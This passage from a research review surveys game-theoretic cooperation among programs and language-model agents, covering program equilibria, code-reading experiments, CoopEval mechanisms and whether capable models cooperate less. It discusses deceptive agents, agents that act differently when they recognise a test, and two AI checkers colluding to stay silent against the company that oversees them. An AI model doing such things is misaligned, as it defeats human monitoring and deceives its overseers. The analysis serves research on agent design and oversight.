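B's owner gains nothing by submitting a program that occasionally defects, as long as ε is at most 1/3. A's simulation of B defects as often as B does in the real game, and A copies the result unless it cooperates blindly, so the share of defections that go unanswered is ε. The limit is the same as for forgiveness in a long repeated game. Defecting more often doesn't help either. With ε = 0.1, a program that always defects averages only 1.4 points. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a limit of two-thirds because it uses a payoff of 4 instead of 5 for defecting on a cooperator.

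The calculation assumes that B can't tell a simulation from the real game. If it could, it would cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

Simulation becomes harder with three players. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that a program which simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε starts 2 × (1 − ε) new simulations on average. With ε = 0.1 that is 1.8, each of which starts another 1.8 on average, so the number can grow without limit. They solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which fixes the depth of the simulations in advance. Each simulated program gets a shortened list, so the process has to end.

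The table compares the programs, assuming the proof searches are long enough. Oesterheld also proved that FairBot and the simulation program cooperate with each other, and that PrudentBot cooperates with the simulation program if it tolerates a small chance of cooperation with a defector.

| Program | With an identical copy | With a reworded copy | With an unconditional cooperator | With a constant defector |
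|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Text matching** | cooperates | defects | defects | defects |
| **FairBot** | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| **PrudentBot** | cooperates | cooperates | defects | defects |
| **Simulation** | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates with probability ε |

### Language models that read and write strategies

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether language models can understand a strategy from its code. They showed 12 models the code of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model, o4-mini, classified 88 per cent of the programs correctly, and 84 per cent after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. GPT-4o Mini scored 49 per cent when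 it answered immediately and 80 per cent when it reasoned first.

Even o4-mini misjudged about one program in eight, on a task that was easier than a real inspection. The task was to judge how a program treats one very simple partner, but an agent inspecting another needs to know how the other will treat the agent itself. The programs also came from a library for ordinary tournaments, where authors have no reason to mislead anyone reading their code.

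In a second experiment, agents running on Kimi-K2 wrote Python programs to play against each other in either the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game. The agents submitted programs over ten stages, and each program played ten rounds. Before writing a new program, an agent saw its partner's previous one, and the new program could read the partner's current code. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where that helped.

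Honest agents, deceptive agents and plain payoff-maximisers all earned the most against honest agents. The deceptive agents exploited honest ones somewhat, but didn't do much better than their partners overall. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner applied replicator dynamics to the payoffs, the plain payoff-maximisers took over the population in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix.

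It's unclear how much of this was due to inspection. Programs used their partner's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler and closer to tit-for-tat, which doesn't require reading any code. A better test would use a one-shot game, where tit-for-tat doesn't help. The experimenter would hide the partner's program in one version, show it in a second, and show a false one in a third. An agent that cooperates equally often in all three isn't responding to what it reads.

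Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, made reading the partner's code part of learning. A language model writes the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, in response to the code of the partner's policy. The model then revises the agent's code using the scores it earns and the results of software tests. The method solved several coordination games and a cooperative foraging task on a grid. Partners in such games have little to gain from misleading code, so the results provide little evidence about social dilemmas.

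### Strategies in plain language

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) used nine strategies, each written as a short document in plain English rather than code. The strategies took turns as dictator and recipient. The dictator could split 60 units equally or take everything. Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and decided what the dictator's strategy required.

Glass assumed that each unit is worth less the more a player already has. Under his formula, sharing lowers the dictator's score by 0.68 points and raises the recipient's by 3.43, so receiving one share makes up for giving five. The table shows four of the strategies, with scores I calculated from the published decisions, which include each strategy's game against itself.

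| Strategy | Shares given, out of 9 | Shares received, out of 9 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share with those who would share with me** | 8 | 8 | 59.1 |
| **Share with cooperators, but not with those who are too generous** | 3 | 7 | 59.0 |
| **Always share** | 9 | 5 | 48.1 |
| **Always take** | 0 | 1 | 40.4 |

Changing a single decision would move a score by at least 0.68, so the order of the top two means little. Both scored well above the unconditional strategies. However, seven of the nine entrants were conditional, and all seven took everything from the constant taker, so its low score depends heavily on which strategies Glass entered.

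The top strategy also has a logical gap. When it meets a copy of itself, "share if the other would share with me" is consistent with both players sharing and with both taking. Löb's theorem settles this for FairBot, and a random first move settles it for the simulation program. In Glass's game, the outcome depended only on the language model's output, which was that both would share. A different model or wording could lead both to take.

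### When inspection leads to collusion

Real agents usually know only some things about each other. For example, two agents may know that they run on the same model, or each may have seen how the other behaves in a few tests. Duclaux and colleagues asked how much of this knowledge agents need to cooperate.

If each player can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the other player, then even with inspection, equilibria in which players don't randomise provably have only the outcomes they would have in the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. For inspection to support cooperation, what a player sees has to be tied to what the other program will do.

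A simulation then gave populations of eight kinds of program varying amounts of information about their partners. A program cooperated if it was confident enough that its partner was of a kind it would cooperate with. When programs required 80 per cent confidence, every population defected if inspection removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty about a partner's identity, but every population cooperated if it removed 48 per cent. When they required only 50 per cent confidence, removing 14 per cent of the uncertainty was enough for cooperation. Programs that required certainty cooperated only if inspection removed all the uncertainty.

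These thresholds are specific to the eight programs in the simulation and depend on an unproved assumption about how long certain proofs have to be. Under the opposite assumption, populations still cooperated when they could see nearly everything, but there was no longer a single threshold.

The same conditions that let agents cooperate also let them collude. Suppose a company uses two AI agents to check each other's work and rewards each for reporting the other's faults. Both would do better if neither reported anything, but each gains by reporting, so they face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which "cooperation" means keeping quiet. The company wants them to defect because their silence harms it, just as buyers are harmed when sellers cooperate to keep prices high. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that designers should control how much such agents can learn about each other. That might mean not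 using copies of one model to check each other, though nobody has yet shown that the thresholds apply to language models.

### Can an agent rely on what it reads?

Most advanced agents are neural networks, and reading a network's parameters doesn't reveal what it will do. Lin and colleagues point out that the parameters are millions of numbers with no clear meaning to another agent. Proving anything about such a network may be impossible, so FairBot would usually find no proof that the other agent will cooperate, and would defect.

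Simulation avoids this problem because it requires only a working copy of the partner's network. But the owner has to provide that copy, which a competitor may refuse to do, and the network must not detect that it is being simulated. The other option is to have the network write a short program that makes the decision, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did. This works only if the program doesn't call the network when making the decision.

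A more basic objection is that an owner may display one program and run another. This is exactly the undetectable replacement that makes inspection useless in the theorem above. The check need not be perfect, though. Suppose a player displays the text-matching program but secretly runs one that always defects. If the partner discovers the switch before it acts, both defect and the cheat earns 1. If not, the cheat earns 5. When the chance of discovery is *v*, cheating doesn't pay as long as

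*v* × 1 + (1 − *v*) × 5 ≤ 3, that is, when *v* ≥ 1/2.

With these payoffs, a check that catches at least half of all switches is enough.

The most direct solution is for one system to both display the programs and run them. In Tennenholtz's setting, a shared computer does this. Cooper and colleagues suggest smart contracts, which are programs that run on a public network, as a present-day example. The players must then trust whoever operates the system, much as they would trust a mediator, and the system must carry out the moves as well as calculate them.

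Testing the partner's agent beforehand is weaker protection. As Duclaux and colleagues note, tests deter cheating only if the agent can't distinguish them from the real interaction. An agent that recognises a test can cooperate during it and then defect when the payoffs are real.

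## Telling the effect of agent design from a general result

In most of the experiments described so far, some agents cooperated and others didn't. Anyone who wants to apply the results needs to know whether a different agent would behave the same way in the same situation. Settling this takes a series of comparisons rather than a single experiment.

### The comparison procedure

The first step is to give different agents the same game. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) put six language models through one group contribution game without messages or a manager. Claude's cooperation rate was 100 per cent, DeepSeek's 64, Grok's 16 and Qwen's zero. Because the game was the same, these differences came from the models. The ranking still depends on the measure. Gemini's cooperation rate was 96 per cent, slightly lower than Claude's, but it gave an average of 12 tokens out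 of 20, compared with Claude's 10.

The second step is to keep the agent the same and change one structural feature. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) told models, before a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, how similar their partner was to them. Six of the nine models defected at 0 per cent similarity and cooperated at 100 per cent, switching somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent.

A simple calculation gives a threshold in that range. Suppose an agent reads the score as the chance *s* that its partner will make the same choice. With the standard payoffs, cooperating earns 3*s* and defecting earns *s* + 5 × (1 − *s*), so cooperating is better when *s* is above 5/7, or 71 per cent. Many game theorists would reject this reasoning, because the agent's choice doesn't cause the partner's and defecting earns more whichever move the partner makes. But a general liking for cooperation wouldn't make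 an agent switch to cooperating above a threshold.

The same change can affect one agent but not another. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds the models were given, with reasoning switched off. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 per cent of the time with one round of history and 25 per cent with 80. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time at both lengths. A researcher who had tested only GPT-OSS-20B might have concluded that longer histories reduce cooperation in general.

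The third step is to repeat both comparisons across model families and generations. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* compares older models with newer ones that reason at length, but warns that the newer models also differ in training data, size and safety training. Switching reasoning on and off within one model isolates its effect better. When Affonso did this, turning reasoning on hardly changed the cooperation rate, which went from 39.8 to 39.3 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 28.5 to 26.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

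Even a result that appears across model families may not be general, because companies train their models on much of the same text. It is more likely to be general if it also appears in fixed programs or reinforcement learners.

The last step is to compare the results with theory and with human data. The theoretical benchmark should be the best reply to the partners the agent met, which *Cooperation Without Adaptation* calculates exactly for its fixed partners. With human data, the change in cooperation between conditions is more informative than the average. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Phi's cooperation averaged 39 per cent over the two conditions and people's averaged 42 per cent. But when partners kept changing, people cooperated less and Phi cooperated more.

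The results of these comparisons usually fit one of four patterns:

| Pattern | What it supports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **All agents shift as theory predicts** | The structure causes the result | Repetition, in the case below |
| **Agents differ widely in the same game** | Design causes the difference | Cooperation rates from 0 to 100 per cent |
| **Only some agents respond to the change** | Design decides whether the structure matters | Length of visible history |
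| **Agents shift in a way theory doesn't predict** | A shared habit or an effect of the prompt | Reputation in longer games, below |

### A worked case: four ways to support cooperation

Tewolde and colleagues designed their benchmark, CoopEval, for this kind of comparison. They changed the mechanism, an addition to the rules that could make cooperation worthwhile, while keeping the six models, the four social dilemmas and the instruction to maximise points the same.

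Two of the dilemmas were the Prisoner's Dilemma and the three-player public goods game described at the start. The third was a trust game in which both players chose at the same time. In the fourth, the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that price. Otherwise both earn the lower price, plus 2 for the seller who named it and minus 2 for the other. Each gains by undercutting the other by 1, so in theory both end up naming 2, although they could have earned 5 each.

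The mechanisms were repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts. A mediator is a third party that moves on behalf of any player who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can read in advance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Two players who delegate earn 3 each, while a player who stays out when the other delegates earns at most 1. A player who delegates alone loses nothing by it, because the mediator defects on its behalf, so delegating is never worse than staying out.

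A contract changes the payoffs through payments between the players. Suppose both agree that anyone who defects on a cooperator must pay the cooperator 3 points. The defector then keeps 2 of its 5 points, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating, and the cooperator gets 3 instead of 0. Cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the other player does. Any payment above 2 points has this effect.

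Tewolde and colleagues had the models write the mediators and contracts themselves. Each model proposed one, and then all of them voted. The winning proposal applied if the players accepted it or delegated to it.

### What the theorem covers

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism can support cooperation among self-interested players. If a game has an outcome that every player prefers to one of its equilibria, the players can reach that outcome's payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which carrying out each threat would be a player's best choice if the occasion arose. For repetition and reputation, the probability that play continues must also be high enough.

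For reputation, the theorem covers only Reputation+, where a player sees its partner's past games, the earlier games of the partner's past partners, and so on. The player needs this record to tell a justified defection from an unprovoked one. For Reputation−, where a player sees only its partner's own past games, the paper proves a weaker result, a Nash equilibrium, which can rest on threats that nobody would want to carry out.

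The theorem assumes a complete history, but the models saw only the last three rounds. With that limit, repetition and both versions of reputation have only the weaker guarantee. The expected loss from punishment is still larger than the gain from defecting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector gains 1 point at once and then loses 1 point in each round of punishment. With a continuation probability of 0.8, it loses an average of 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 points over three rounds of punishment. The margin relative to the gain is smallest in the trust game, where a defector gains 10 points and loses about 11.7.

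Universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, so the theorem doesn't predict how much agents will cooperate.

### What the models did

The table gives the percentage of the possible gain that the models achieved, where 0 is what they would earn if everyone defected and 100 is what they would earn if everyone cooperated. I calculated the figures for the single games from the published payoffs. The last column shows the average after replicator dynamics.

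| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| **Repetition** | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 | 99 |
| **Reputation−** | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 | not measured |
| **Reputation+** | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 | not measured |
| **Mediation** | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 | 100 |
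| **Contracts** | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 | 100 |

Repetition had the clearest structural effect. It raised the average in every game, and all six models earned more with it in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The gain was much smaller in the three-player game, where an agent can't retaliate against one player alone.

The models did not become more cooperative as the continuation probability rose from 0.7 to 0.9 in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues describe repetition as insensitive to this probability. But with their payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation at any continuation probability above 0.5, so theory predicts no change over that range. A test at 0.3, below that threshold, would be more informative.

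The Reputation results are harder to explain, because the fuller record should make cooperation easier to sustain but produced lower scores in all four games. Under Reputation−, the models also achieved less as the expected number of rounds rose. Their share of the possible gain in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 54 per cent at a continuation probability of 0.7 to 32 per cent at 0.9, which theory does not explain. The models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. They may have had trouble using the records, in which case a different format could change the result.

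The human comparison doesn't help much. Tewolde and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave more under indirect than under direct reciprocity, but the experiment tested whether people who had received help then helped someone else, not whether people rewarded a good reputation.

All the mechanisms can support cooperation in theory, so the theorem can't explain why contracts did so much better than reputation. One possible reason is that a good contract removes the need to predict what others will do. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts made full cooperation a choice that no player could improve on, whatever the others did. Under reputation, 58 per cent of the models' explanations mentioned uncertainty about the other players.

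The models' design mattered more under some mechanisms than others. With repetition, their average scores ranged from 50 to 65 per cent. With mediation, they ranged from 24 per cent for GPT-4o to 87 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was best and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

Replicator dynamics raised the average to almost 100 per cent under repetition, mediation and contracts, and lowered it to 2 per cent without a mechanism. No model changed how it played, but under these mechanisms the models that cooperated well with each other spread. Each combination of models played only three times per game, so some models may have spread because of lucky runs. Tewolde and colleagues couldn't apply the method to reputation, because partners changed every round and there was no separate payoff for each pairing.

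### Why the same models defect in one study and cooperate in another

Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, took part in both studies, so they are the best guide to the conflict mentioned at the start between the one-shot results of Tewolde and colleagues and Affonso's repeated games:

| | Tewolde and colleagues, one-shot | Tewolde and colleagues, repeated | Affonso |
|---|---|---|---|
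| **Length** | One round | 80% chance of another round | Ten rounds, announced |
| **Instruction** | Maximise own points | Maximise own points | None |
| **Opponents** | The six models | The six models | Fixed strategies; for Gemini also other models |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | Almost always defects | 81% of the possible gain in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperates 69% of the time |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | Almost always defects | 77% of the possible gain in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperates 57% of the time |

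The two sets of repeated games had broadly similar results, although the share of the gain and the cooperation rate are different measures and Affonso's rates cover ten games. The length of the game probably explains most of the conflict, because the models cooperated once the game was repeated, even though they were still instructed to maximise their own points.

The instruction to maximise points may explain some of the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still cooperated in 32 per cent of Affonso's announced last rounds, so it might also cooperate in some one-shot games without that instruction. Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in the last round, so the instruction may matter less for Google's models.

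A model's knowledge of its opponent can matter even in a single round. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told models to maximise their own reward and told them that the other player was running the same model. GPT-5.6 Luna then achieved roughly half of the possible gain in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The study did not test models without the information about the other player, but the similarity experiment described above suggests that it made a difference.

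To separate these explanations, an experimenter could keep the model snapshot and payoffs fixed and vary whether the game lasts one round or ten, whether the prompt tells the agent to maximise its points, and whether the agent plays fixed strategies or other models. Six conditions are enough, because the type of opponent can't affect the agent's choice in a one-shot game if the agent knows nothing about the opponent beforehand. With 100 games in each condition, the standard error of a difference between two conditions would be at most about 7 percentage points. The most useful condition would be the one-shot game without the instruction to maximise points, which neither study included.

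### Do more capable models cooperate less?

This claim comes partly from experiments such as *Corrupted by Reasoning*, where reasoning models contributed less than conventional ones to a public good. Tewolde and colleagues instead found a difference between newer and older models. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B defected in one-shot games even without extended reasoning, and only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time. The researchers speculate that this is because companies now train all their models on text written by reasoning models.

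In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed the incentive to defect. Ten copies of a model each had tasks that required information held by the others. The copies lost nothing by sharing information and were told to maximise the whole group's revenue. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79 per cent of the tasks that perfect play would have completed, o3-mini 50 per cent and the more capable o3 only 17 per cent.

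Yadav and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 between general capability and performance across their eight models, and they take this to mean that capability doesn't predict cooperation. But with so few models, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the data are compatible with a strong relationship in either direction.

Yadav and colleagues automated half of the exchange to try to separate unwillingness from incompetence as causes of poor performance. When the system answered every request automatically, o3 reached 95 per cent of perfect play, so it could ask for information and complete its tasks. It reached only 15 per cent when the system made the requests and o3 had to answer them. Talk of withholding or bargaining appeared in 39 per cent of o3's private reasoning, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. A small bonus for sharing almost tripled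 o3's output.

The same test is less convincing for o3-mini. Automating the requests should have helped it or made no difference, but its score fell from 50 to 17 per cent. In the ordinary version, it shared information in response to about 95 per cent of requests. The volume of automatic requests may have confused it, so the low score doesn't show that it was unwilling to help.

Results for newer models are also mixed. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) gave five copies of a model the same prediction problems, with each copy responsible only for its own score. The prompt mentioned a shared message board but didn't ask the copies to use it. Among OpenAI's models, the stronger ones posted more, from no messages per run for GPT-6 Luna to about 35 for GPT-6 Astra. But Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus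 5.5 posted nothing. Gemini 4 Argon posted about 29 messages and Claude Fable 5.1 about 5, although they did almost equally well alone. With the board, Argon's score rose from 0.63 to 0.94 out of 1.

These are recent systems. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, dates the Claude models and Argon to September and October 2026. However, the agents gave up almost nothing by sharing in either experiment, so neither was a social dilemma. The experiments show that capability doesn't reliably make models less helpful, but they don't show what capable models do when helping means giving up points.

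In one-shot dilemmas, Sinishaw and colleagues found no consistent relationship between model size and performance. But the open models they tested had at most 14 billion parameters, and they ran the two larger commercial models differently, so they couldn't separate the effect of capability from the effect of those differences.

More of the evidence fits a narrower claim, which Teo describes as a view in the literature, that more capable models play more as theory predicts for self-interested agents. They would cooperate less when cooperation doesn't benefit them and more when it does. GPT-4o, the oldest model in CoopEval, fits this view because it cooperated most in one-shot games but earned the least under repetition, mediation and contracts. In the gossip experiment described earlier, DeepSeek with reasoning gave in every round when giving was in its interest and never when it wasn't.

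There are also exceptions. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57 per cent of announced last rounds, when defecting would have earned more, and o3 withheld information that would have helped it meet its stated goal. A proper test would give several generations of one model family the same one-shot and repeated dilemmas with the same instruction. If the narrower claim is correct, more capable models should cooperate less in the one-shot dilemmas and more in the repeated ones.

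### Which findings are general?

The table sorts the main findings by how far they extend beyond the agents that produced them. A finding counts as supported if it has a theoretical explanation and appears in more than one kind of agent.

| Finding | Placing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Repetition makes cooperation possible but not certain** | Supported across kinds of agent | Fixed programs and language models cooperate in repeated games, while naive learners often still defect. Theory allows both outcomes. |
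| **Self-interested agents usually defect in one-shot dilemmas** | Supported across kinds of agent | Naive learners and most recent language models do so. Telling a model that its partner is similar can change this. |
| **Accidental defections damage strict reciprocity, and some forgiveness repairs it** | Supported across kinds of agent | The result follows from the payoffs. Errors also reduced cooperation in Axelrod's replayed tournament and among strategies written by language models. |
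| **How often an agent forgives or cooperates in the last round** | Dependent on agent design | Models differ widely in the same games, and rates change between releases. |
| **Whether agents keep their promises** | Dependent on agent design | In a game where honesty paid, Claude kept every promise while two other models broke more than half in the first round. Incentives matter too. |
| **Whether independent learners come to cooperate** | Dependent on agent design | Naive learners usually defect, but some Q-learners reciprocate, and training against varied partners can change the outcome. |
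| **Contracts and mediators work better than repetition** | Not yet tested widely enough | The ranking comes from one comparison of six models. |
| **Reputation supports cooperation between strangers** | Not yet tested widely enough | Gossip raised giving in all eight models in one study, but plain records helped much less in CoopEval. Nobody has compared the two with the same models. |
| **Agents check reliable partners less** | Not yet tested widely enough | Theory predicts it and most of Chen's six snapshots did it, but only with one scripted partner. |
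| **Punishment leaves groups better off** | Not yet tested widely enough | The effect on people varies with the setting, and some language models may not have known that others had punished them. |
| **Inspection makes one-shot cooperation possible** | Not yet tested widely enough | Proofs cover simple programs. The main test in which language models wrote programs used repeated games, where agents can reciprocate without inspection. |
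| **More capable models cooperate less** | Not yet tested widely enough | Results conflict, and the newest models have mostly faced tasks in which helping is free. |
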